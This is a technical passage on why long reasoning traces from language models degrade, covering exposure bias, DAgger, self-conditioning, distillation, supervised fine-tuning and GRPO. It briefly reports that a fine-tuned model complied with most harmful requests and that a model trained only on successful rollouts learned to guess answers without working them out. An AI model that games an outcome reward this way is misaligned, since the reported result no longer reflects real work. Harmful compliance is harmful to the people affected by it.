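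This guarantee depends on several conditions. The learner must achieve a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which may be harder to handle than the expert's. The proof for DAgger also assumes a convex loss function, which neural network training generally lacks, and about as many rounds of training as the task has steps. Most importantly, the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If it can't, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the error can again grow quadratically.

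Reasoning models do not always recover from errors. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the teacher usually continued the loops that its student had begun, so its corrections at that point would have taught the student to keep looping.

On-policy distillation resembles DAgger. Outcome-reward RL differs from both because it scores the whole attempt instead of providing a correct next step. Ranzato and colleagues proposed using RL to address exposure bias in language models in 2015, before reasoning models existed.

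### Does success shrink exponentially with length?

A popular argument holds that long outputs are bound to fail. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it succeeds over $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets 100 steps right 37% of the time and 500 steps right less than 1% of the time.

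*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula, that small gains in accuracy can allow much longer tasks. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$ is $\ln s / \ln p$, where $p$ is its accuracy per step. For a success rate of one half, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The researchers also had models look up and add long lists of numbers in a single response, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, that requires an error rate of about 1 in 10,000, so rates that low are evidently achievable.

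Sinha and colleagues state the formula's two assumptions: accuracy is the same at every step, and the model never corrects a mistake. The second is false for reasoning models, whose traces contain many corrections.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and that a model on the wrong track recovers with probability $r$. After $t$ steps, the probability of being on the right track is

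$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^t .$$

The table gives this probability after 500 steps.

| Chance of recovering, per step | 1% chance of going wrong | 0.5% chance of going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% | 67% |
| 9% | 90% | 95% |
| 18% | 95% | 97% |

With no recovery, a model with a 1% error rate per step eventually goes off track and stays there. With a 9% chance of recovering at each step, it settles within about 50 steps into being on track 90% of the time. From then on, only the ratio of the recovery chance $r$ to the error rate $e$ matters, so doubling $r$ helps as much as halving $e$. Training that teaches a model to recover could therefore stabilize long traces even if the model made as many mistakes as before.

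The calculation assumes recovery stays equally likely however long the model has been on the wrong track. Loops violate this assumption because they become harder to leave with each repetition. Suppose a model on the wrong track also has a 1% chance per step of entering a loop that it never leaves. The probability of being on track after 500 steps is then 58% instead of 90%, and after 5,000 steps it is below 1%. So exponential decay returns if some mistakes are permanent, although it is much slower than in the original argument.

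### How often models recover

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measures recovery directly. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, and had it continue from there. The model explicitly corrected the error in 27% of these continuations. In others it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Because the 27% applies to a whole continuation rather than a single step, it can't be used as $r$ in the formula.

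Models seem to recover from mistakes less often when they act as agents, carrying out a task through a series of actions such as running code. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes from failed software and computer-use tasks. Agents usually noticed a mistake only after an error message. Without one, they caught it in about one run in seven. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run but only 39% in the last third, and the rest followed from earlier mistakes. Failed runs will contain few successful recoveries, so these figures probably understate how well agents recover.

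### Why imitation need not get worse with length

The strongest theoretical objection to this account is that ordinary imitation may not suffer from compounding errors at all. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions a learner trained on demonstrations alone does no worse on long tasks than on short ones. Their result applies to training with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses.

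Minimizing this loss over whole traces amounts to finding the student most likely to have written all of them. The researchers measure the distance between student and teacher by the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$, which compares the probabilities that the two assign to complete traces and is zero if they are identical. Given $n$ traces and a set of $|\Pi|$ possible students that includes one identical to the teacher, they show that

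$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the traces does not appear in this bound.

The next step is simplest when the teacher always writes the same trace for a given question. Teacher and student then write identical text until their first disagreement, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is writing. A bound on that probability in the teacher's contexts therefore also holds in the student's own. If the task is scored as right or wrong, the student can lose at most one point, even if it fails completely after a disagreement. Its expected score is then at most $4D^2$ below the teacher's, whatever the length of the trace.

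This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues studied how low that rate gets after training on a given number of traces. Longer traces contain more tokens to learn from, and under their conditions the error rate per step falls fast enough to offset the extra steps.

The conditions are demanding, however:

- The student must be able to represent the teacher exactly.
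- The total score must not grow with length. Scoring only the final answer satisfies this.
- The difficulty of learning the task must not grow with length either. It helps that a transformer uses the same weights at every step.
- Training must come close to the lowest possible loss, added up over the whole trace.

The last condition is easy to overlook because an average excess loss of 0.001 per token would barely show on a training curve. Over a trace of 30,000 tokens, that loss adds up to 30, and the bound on the lost score is then too large to guarantee anything.

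A teacher that samples its text at random is also harder to imitate. Halving the gap between student and teacher then generally takes about four times as many traces, instead of twice as many. The bound still does not depend on length, provided the score does not depend on it.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on tasks of different lengths. They gave each student the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle represent the teacher exactly. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, students did about as well over 500 steps as over 50, or slightly better. But a small transformer that had to complete sequences of nested brackets did worse on longer sequences, given the same number of demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to the task itself becoming more complex with length, and the size of the teacher's weights, a rough measure of complexity, did increase.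 Long reasoning probably resembles the bracket task more than the walking task, since a longer proof usually has more to keep track of.

They also proved that under these conditions, corrections on the learner's own mistakes bring no general improvement, but they constructed exceptions. In one two-step task, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, while the right response to a poor first action is easy to learn. A learner restricted to demonstrations needs many of them, but one that can ask for corrections needs only a few attempts because it can learn to recover from a poor first action. A small student of a strong reasoning model may well be in a similar position, unable to match the teacher's best ideas but able to learn what to do after a bad one.

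### When the student cannot match its teacher

A distilled student is usually much smaller than its teacher, so it often cannot represent the teacher exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that the error again depends on the length of the sequence.

Rohatgi and colleagues constructed problems in which next-token training produces a student much further from the teacher than the best student available. If the best student has a squared distance of $d^2$ from the teacher, the trained student's squared distance is of the order of $d^2T$ for traces of $T$ tokens, until it reaches the order of 1, where the two distributions have little in common. Leaving constant factors aside, if $d^2$ is 0.0001, the trained student's squared distance is roughly 0.05 for 500 tokens and 1 for 10,000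 tokens. Even unlimited training data would not help, because the loss measures average fit to the teacher's tokens, and the student with the best fit does not always write the best complete traces.

The student in the graph task made a similar compromise when it spread its probability over all five paths.

Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that changing the loss can't fully solve the problem as long as training adds up a separate loss for each token. This limit applies even to some methods that train the learner on text it generated, so on-policy text alone does not guarantee a solution. However, the proof relies on artificial problems in which the best student differs from the teacher by an exponentially small amount. It rules out a general guarantee but does not estimate how much the problem affects a real distilled model.

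In principle, a learner can avoid the dependence on length by comparing whole traces instead of single tokens. This method is far too slow to use, and the researchers proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can fully match it even for a simple class of models. These results concern learning from a teacher's traces alone. Outcome-reward RL also uses information about which attempts succeed, so the proof does not apply to it directly, but the theory does not show that RL avoids the problem either.

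It is not known whether distilled reasoning models mostly lack the capacity to represent their teachers or have the capacity but fail to learn to use it. The 12-layer transformer in the graph task had enough capacity but did not learn the long paths. Either failure can invalidate the guarantee of Foster and colleagues.

### Errors in the context that cause new errors

The $p^t$ argument also assumes constant accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption using a task with easy steps. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, added its value to a running total, and reported the new total without showing any working.

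Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models compared, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Earlier mistakes therefore did not count against later turns, but accuracy still fell as the task went on.

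This could be an effect of the growing context or of the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

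Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it. This is likely because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, which helps when the context contains good examples but hurts when it contains the model's own mistakes.

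Other experiments support this finding. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that wrong statements earlier in a long answer make later statements less accurate, and that length has a separate harmful effect. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models were given one of their own failed commands with its error message. At temperature zero, they then wrote exactly the same command in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the context, regardless of the message beside it. This resembles the copying that makes it hard for a model to leave a loop.

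### Inherited errors and new ones

A long output can end in a wrong answer because the model keeps making new mistakes, or because it carries one old mistake to the end. Serval (October 2026) separated these possibilities in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a 400-step task. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to increase a counter by one, add the numbers, and say whether the code had appeared before.

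Over 20 runs, the model never got the counter wrong. The accuracy of its additions didn't clearly decline, although the data can't exclude a moderate decline. Only its recognition of repeated codes clearly got worse, with the rate of first errors rising from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the runs to 1.1% in the second. The model missed many repeats of codes that had last appeared 150 or more steps earlier. It also reported new codes as repeats, once in the first half and 39 times in the second.

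Earlier mistakes do not seem to explain all of this. When Serval counted only the steps that followed an error-free history, the rate of recognition errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The counts are small, but they suggest that a model can become less reliable simply because it has more to remember.

Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number without correcting it. Each new step was correct given the previous count, so the turn-by-turn measure of Sinha and colleagues would have registered no further errors. When a message with the correct count preceded every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

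A block of irrelevant text before each record caused counter errors in all 20 runs but had little or no effect on the additions. Long reasoning traces contain many digressions, which may disrupt a model's record of its progress in the same way. But Serval tested only non-thinking models from one family, on one artificial task.

### What thinking models do differently

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models with thinking mode on, which write a reasoning trace before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers mention RL as one possible explanation, since it rewards success instead of a likely continuation.

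The way these models were trained to reason makes that explanation doubtful. Sinha and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models received the full four-stage training, which includes RL, while the smaller ones were distilled from them with a tenth of the computation. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) lists Qwen3-32B among the flagships and all models up to 14 billion parameters among the students. These students first imitated their teachers' answers. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the next phase, in which the students generated their own responses and training moved their token probabilities towards the teacher's.

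The smaller models thus learned their thinking mode without undergoing outcome-reward RL themselves. They may have gained some resistance to errors from teachers that had undergone it, and they also trained on their own text. Their results are therefore compatible with a benefit from on-policy training, but they don't show that rewards were necessary.

The way reasoning traces were handled is another possible explanation, separate from on-policy training. The software deleted each trace after its turn, and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. The models seem to have recalculated each total from scratch, so the wrong answers in the history had little influence. Two further experiments fit this explanation. Gemma3-12B, which has no thinking mode, sustained the task for longer when its context contained only the most recent turns. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step still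 showed self-conditioning when all their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, with errors added.

Nothing is deleted within a single long trace, so a model at token 30,000 still has every earlier mistake in its context, along with the reasoning that led to it. The stability that thinking models show from one turn to the next may therefore not carry over to a long trace. Even QwQ-32B, which learned to reason by RL, could correct its student's first error on the divisibility problem but not the loop that later developed from it.

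## How far better supervised training goes

In theory, imitation can work over long outputs, so the loops and runaway lengths of distilled models may come from poorly done SFT rather than from SFT itself. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that the result of SFT on long traces depends on how long the training runs, how good the traces are, and how capable the model was initially. If SFT fails in an experiment that falls short on one of these, the setup may be at fault rather than the method.

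Ren and colleagues mainly dispute the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which Chu and colleagues made popular in 2025. They object that Chu's experiments used no long reasoning traces. Huan and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion about mathematics, trained only briefly, and Wu and colleagues used solutions of uneven quality. Many other comparisons relied on small or early models. The dispute is mostly about whether skills learned in mathematics carry over to other subjects, but Ren and colleagues also tracked the length of the models' answers in their experiments.

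### Longer and worse before better

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 mathematics problems, each with a correct trace from DeepSeek-R1. After training on 8,000 traces, the models wrote much longer answers but solved fewer problems. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen2.5-14B, and Gemma3-1B lost about three quarters of its original accuracy.

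More data reversed the decline in most models. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above it after 32,000. Two of the smallest models never recovered. After 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11%, and Gemma3-1B from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues think that a model picks up the style of long reasoning before the substance. In the Qwen models, fine-tuning on 8,000 traces raised the share of responses with some reflection, such as rechecking a step, from under 5% to about 75%. In the two sizes they describe in detail, reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. They also tested the models on plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, which requires no strategy. Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. They take this as evidence that errors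 accumulate in longer responses. The result fits that explanation, but the fine-tuning may also have made the model worse at each calculation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

These training runs differed in batch size as well as in the amount of data. Luo and colleagues used batches of 8 examples for the smallest dataset and 128 for the largest, so every model received between 3,000 and 4,000 updates. The recovery therefore didn't come from more updates. It could have come from the greater variety of problems, or from the larger batches, which make each update less noisy.

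Ren and colleagues found a similar dip within a single training run. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without any chat training, on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct traces from Qwen3-32B. They made eight passes over the data, with 80 updates per pass. The table shows averages over three runs. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, which the training data did not cover.

| Updates | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens per answer | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | Tokens per answer |
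|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 3,900 | 41.8% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3% | 25,300 | 29.3% | 23,300 |
| 80 | 48.3% | 20,100 | 46.1% | 17,000 |
| 640 | 66.0% | 16,600 | 63.4% | 9,000 |

After one pass over the training data, the model's answers to science questions were 17 times as long as before, but its accuracy had risen only four points. Seven more passes cut the length of its answers nearly in half and added another 17 points. Repetition itself seems to matter. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, the model scored 61.7% on the AIME after eight passes over 2,500 problems and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000. The model can also be overtrained. When the learning rate was doubled and held constant over 16 passes, accuracy eventually fell and the answers grew longer again.

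The two studies give different results on how much data a model needs. Four passes over 8,000 traces left Qwen2.5-14B below its starting point, but eight passes over 2,500 were enough for a large gain in Qwen3-14B-Base. Luo and colleagues cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, half of Ren and colleagues' limit, which penalizes a model more heavily during its long-winded phase. The Qwen3 model is also from a later generation, and Ren and colleagues suspect that much depends on what a model learned before fine-tuning.

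Ren and colleagues then compared SFT with RL, using the same starting model, the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT reached 66.0% on the AIME, and the better of two RL runs reached 19.7%. This is a poor test of the two methods, as they partly acknowledge, because they did not match the amount of computation and the SFT model had correct solutions from a stronger teacher, while the RL model had only its own attempts. The results do refute the idea that SFT always generalizes worse, since SFT also did better on science and programming. But the fine-tuned model complied fully with 54% of harmful requests, up from 20%.

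### Small models that never get past the dip

The same training failed with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After all 640 updates, its answers to AIME problems averaged 29,900 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so most must have reached the limit or come close. Its accuracy fell from 5.7% before the training to 5.0%. In one case, the model found the right candidates early and then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

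To see what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the small model and the 14-billion-parameter model gave to the tokens in 11 long training traces. The larger model gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. The difference was largest at words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the argument moves forward or changes direction. The small model had learned the calculations reasonably well, but it had not learned when to reconsider or try something else.

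This is close to what Pipis and colleagues' mechanism requires: a student that can imitate the easy parts of a trace but can't tell which step comes next. Eleven traces are a small sample, though, and nobody has shown that the errors at these words cause the loops. If they do, more examples of the same kind may not help much. Even after training on 1.2 million traces, OpenThinker3-7B still looped more often than its teacher.

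### Which traces to imitate

Data quality made a large difference in the experiments of Ren and colleagues. When they replaced the teacher's traces with short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps, Qwen3-14B-Base did not improve in mathematics, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long traces from a toy game, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, raised the model's AIME accuracy from 14.7% to 41.7%. The game involves hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model must have learned something about how to search for a solution and check it.

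Training on correct traces can also help a model more or less depending on which model wrote them. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces for the same 500,000 or so problems from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct answers. All four student models did better when trained on the gpt-oss traces. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6% instead of 49.5%, and Llama3.1-8B scored 50.5% instead of 29.5%. Neither longer training nor raising the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens closed the gap.

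Yet the students' training loss was much lower on the DeepSeek traces, about 0.2 to 0.3 compared with 0.6. Li and colleagues call this a paradox, but it is less strange than it looks. The expected loss per token is the sum of two parts,

$$\text{loss} = H(\text{teacher}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student}).$$

The first part measures how unpredictable the teacher's text is, and no student can reduce it. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. A low loss can therefore mean only that the teacher writes predictable text, which makes training loss a poor way to choose a teacher. Li and colleagues found that the DeepSeek traces contain more routine tokens, such as the digits of a simple sum, and that the loss at words that mark a turn in the argument was similar for both teachers.

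The researchers had another model label every step in a sample of the traces. New ideas made up 33% of the steps in the DeepSeek traces and 23% in the gpt-oss traces. The step right after a new idea proposed yet another one 53% of the time in the DeepSeek traces and 34% of the time in the gpt-oss traces. DeepSeek-R1 often moves on to a new idea without working out the last one, and its students did the same. Some returned to ideas they had already ruled out. A strong teacher can presumably still succeed with this habit because it recognizes the right idea when it comes up, but a weaker student may not.

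Li and colleagues then removed the 10% of DeepSeek traces with the highest share of steps containing words like "perhaps" or "alternatively". This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 54.9% to 58.5% with the 96,000-token limit. Removing the 10% with the lowest share left it at 54.5%. Removing the longest 20% of traces lowered it to 48.4%, so the length of the traces was not the problem. Jumping between ideas could therefore also explain part of the extra repetition in the s1 models that learned from long DeepSeek-R1 traces.

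Filtering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.4% to at best 59.6%, less than half of the way to the 62.7% it reached with the other teacher's gpt-oss traces. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not loop rates, so the effect on endless repetition is a guess.

### Imitating one's own best answers

Another way to improve the data is to let the student write it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, applied this method to two models already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each update has four steps:

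1. Take 64 mathematics problems and have the current model write eight answers to each.
2. Keep the answers that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and discard the rest.
3. Raise the probability of every token in the remaining answers, with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. Discard these answers too, and have the updated model write new ones to the next problems.

Zhao and colleagues arrived at this procedure by simplifying RL. They started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL method behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO gives each attempt $o_i$ in a group of $G$ attempts a reward $R_i$ and weights its update by

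$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

An attempt with a positive weight becomes more likely, and one with a negative weight becomes less likely. The researchers removed the division by the standard deviation, the subtraction of the mean, and a separate penalty for moving away from the original model. With a reward of 1 for a correct and concise answer and 0 for any other, the update is

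$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i \,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(o_{i,t} \mid x,\, o_{i,1:t-1}\right),$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest remaining answer in the batch. Every discarded answer has a weight of zero and drops out, and what is left is the SFT update on the others. The choice of $M$ turned out to be important. When the researchers divided by each answer's own length instead, short answers had too much influence, and both length and accuracy collapsed after about 250 updates.

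If three of 16 attempts succeed, as in the earlier example, the mean reward is 3/16. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO therefore gives each success a weight of about 0.81 and each failure about −0.19. Fine-tuning on only the successful attempts gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure 0, so the failures lose probability only because the successes gain it.

So the same procedure counts as SFT because of its loss, and as a simple form of RL because of where the text comes from and how the researchers select it. Much of the argument over "SFT versus RL" is about the source and selection of the text, neither of which can be inferred from the name of the loss.

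On average over five mathematics benchmarks, the method shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The larger model's answers went from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Its answers to the 2025 AIME still averaged about 4,000 tokens, so it did not just learn to stop at 3,500.

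Zhao and colleagues attribute the result mainly to fresh data. As a test, they generated and filtered enough answers for 50 updates at once, trained on them, and repeated this seven times. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers then became only a little shorter, and its accuracy fell substantially. The training answers still came from the model itself and were never more than 50 updates old, so such a large difference is surprising and deserves replication.

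The method can only reinforce what the student sometimes gets right. Before the training, the smaller model solved 73.5% of problems at least once in 16 or 64 attempts, and afterwards it solved 73.6%. The training removed much unnecessary text, but there is no sign that it taught the model steps it could not find before.

### SFT as preparation for reinforcement learning

*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict the claim that SFT makes long outputs unstable. Ramos, Alves and Martins trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They first used SFT on about 193,000 synthetic questions and answers, mixed with some shorter tasks, and then RL combined with feedback from a teacher. They report that the SFT stage stabilizes the model's long attempts, and that the same RL without it gave a worse balance between long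 and short tasks.

The contradiction mostly disappears because the long text in this work was the input. The model read up to 128,000 tokens written by someone else, which contained none of its own mistakes, and its answers were limited to 32,768 tokens. In testing, the researchers also used a presence penalty, which discourages loops by lowering the score of every token that the answer already contains. And Qwen3-1.7B could already reason at length before they started, unlike the base model of the same size that got stuck in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

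"Stable" also has a different meaning here, namely that after SFT, enough of the model's attempts are good for RL to learn from. A model can be stable in this sense and still have exposure bias, which Ramos and colleagues name as a weakness of SFT. When they continued SFT for about as long as the RL stage would have taken, none of their four average scores moved by more than 0.3 points. The full recipe, by contrast, raised accuracy on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, from 11.0% to 44.5% at 128,000 tokens.

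Whether SFT helps later RL seems to depend on how much SFT the model gets. Luo and colleagues ran RL on three versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models: the original chat model, one fine-tuned on 8,000 traces, and one fine-tuned on 128,000. Throughout RL, the models fine-tuned on 8,000 traces stayed less accurate and more verbose than the original models. Those fine-tuned on 128,000 ended up the most accurate, even at 0.5 billion parameters, where SFT alone had made the model worse. A model that has only learned to imitate its teacher's style is a bad starting point for RL, but a model's accuracy right after SFT does not show how accurate it will be after RL.

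### Failures that better data leaves in place

Better supervised training clearly removes some of the excess length. That part comes from ending training too early, imitating a teacher that jumps between ideas, and not training on short solutions. For a capable model on problems it can solve, these causes may explain most of the trouble.

Even in the best case, a model's average answer to hard problems can be longer than any trace it trained on. After full training, the 14-billion-parameter model of Ren and colleagues averaged 16,600 tokens on the AIME, though its training traces had at most 16,384. Some of that length may be useful, since the teacher might need as many tokens on such hard problems. But the model still got a third of the answers wrong, and exposure bias may account for some of the excess length.

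Supervised training still fails most clearly on very small students, which did not improve enough with either 220,000 correct traces or repeated passes over good ones. These experiments also don't show what happens at much greater lengths, because none allowed outputs longer than 96,000 tokens. Cleaner proofs might have prevented the length explosion that Qu and colleagues saw, but these outputs were too short to test that.

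## What reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts changes

GRPO, the method that Zhao and colleagues reduced to fine-tuning on good answers, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same question.

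### One GRPO update

Suppose that a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice.

1. The current model writes eight rollouts.
2. A checker gives a reward of 1 to the two rollouts with the correct final answer and 0 to the other six. A rollout that hits the training cap before giving an answer also gets 0.
3. Subtracting the mean reward, 0.25, leaves 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure.
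4. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58.
5. Every token receives the advantage of its rollout. The update makes the tokens of the two successes more likely and those of the six failures less likely.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives that if a share $p$ of the rollouts succeeds, a rollout with reward $r$ has the advantage $(r-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the advantages are +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure. This assumes a standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts, as in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026). Software that divides by one less would give +1.62 and −0.54.

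The two successes together have the same weight as the six failures, 3.46 on each side. Each success gets more weight when successes are rarer. With one success in eight, the advantages are +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure, and with four they are +1 and −1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the extra weight on very hard and very easy problems as a bias and drops the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this gives less weight to problems with only a few correct attempts, which may be the ones worth learning from.

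GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The update maximizes the average over all tokens of

$$\min\left[\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right],$$

where $A$ is the advantage and clip keeps $\rho$ within the given range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a successful rollout that started at a probability of 0.30 gets no further encouragement above 0.36, and one from a failed rollout gets no further penalty below 0.24. The original method also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. After the update, the model writes new rollouts and the cycle repeats.

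### How this differs from copying a teacher

The model generates all the contexts in the eight rollouts itself, including those that follow its mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* includes a fairly clean test of how much this matters. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, taken either from the initial model or from the current one. Both versions did about equally well early on, but the one trained on the current model's answers was clearly ahead later. Zhao and colleagues also found that training on answers from an older version of the model hurt performance.

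Unlike DAgger, GRPO scores only whole rollouts, so the model can't learn to recover from a mistake unless some of its rollouts recover from it.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO also directly lowers the probability of failed attempts, through a part of the update called the negative gradient. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO did better than a method that fine-tunes the model on its own newly sampled correct answers. But the GRPO runs used a learned reward model that gave graded scores, so the gain may not come from the negative gradient alone.

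Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the student for a correct result rather than for resembling a teacher. In the analysis by Pipis and colleagues, the student with the lowest loss restates facts 30% of the time because its teacher does. An outcome reward gives the student no reason to keep that habit. The student also earns the same reward if it solves the problem by a slower method that its teacher would never use.

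The same freedom allows bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on its successful rollouts, and it learned to guess answers without working them out.

### Where the probability goes

Lowering one token's probability must raise that of others. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out which ones benefit. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi$. Up to a common factor, an update on a token $y$ with advantage $A$ changes the scores by

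$$\Delta z_y \propto A\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto -A\,\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v .$$

Suppose a model has written an answer and gives the end marker a probability of 0.6, "Wait" 0.3 and "Alternatively" 0.1. If it stops there and the answer is wrong, the end marker's score falls by 0.4 units, while the score of "Wait" rises by 0.3 and that of "Alternatively" by 0.1. The penalty mostly raises the scores of alternatives to which the model already gave more probability. If the answer is right, the changes reverse, and the scores of both alternatives fall even if they would also have led to a correct answer.

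Under this formula, a token with a probability of 0.9999 is penalized by only 0.0001 units when its rollout fails. In a locked loop of 20,000 such tokens, the penalties add up to 2 units, about as much as for four tokens with a probability of 0.5. RL can therefore do little about a loop that has already locked. It has a better chance of changing the steps that lead into the loop, where the model still gives other tokens substantial probability.

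### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the correct attempts in one version of the training and only the incorrect ones in another. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

Training on successes alone made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at solving problems on the first attempt, but when allowed more than eight attempts, it solved fewer problems than the original model. Training on failures alone improved on the original model for nearly every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched PPO and GRPO. With its thinking mode switched off, Qwen3-4B reached 94.0% accuracy on the MATH test set after training on failures alone and 93.9% after GRPO, but did not improve after training on successes alone. The original model reached 94.5% with thinking mode on.

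The difference is visible in the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly when Zhu and colleagues trained on successes but stayed near its original level when they trained on failures. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves a version of this result for right-or-wrong rewards, and *EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions.

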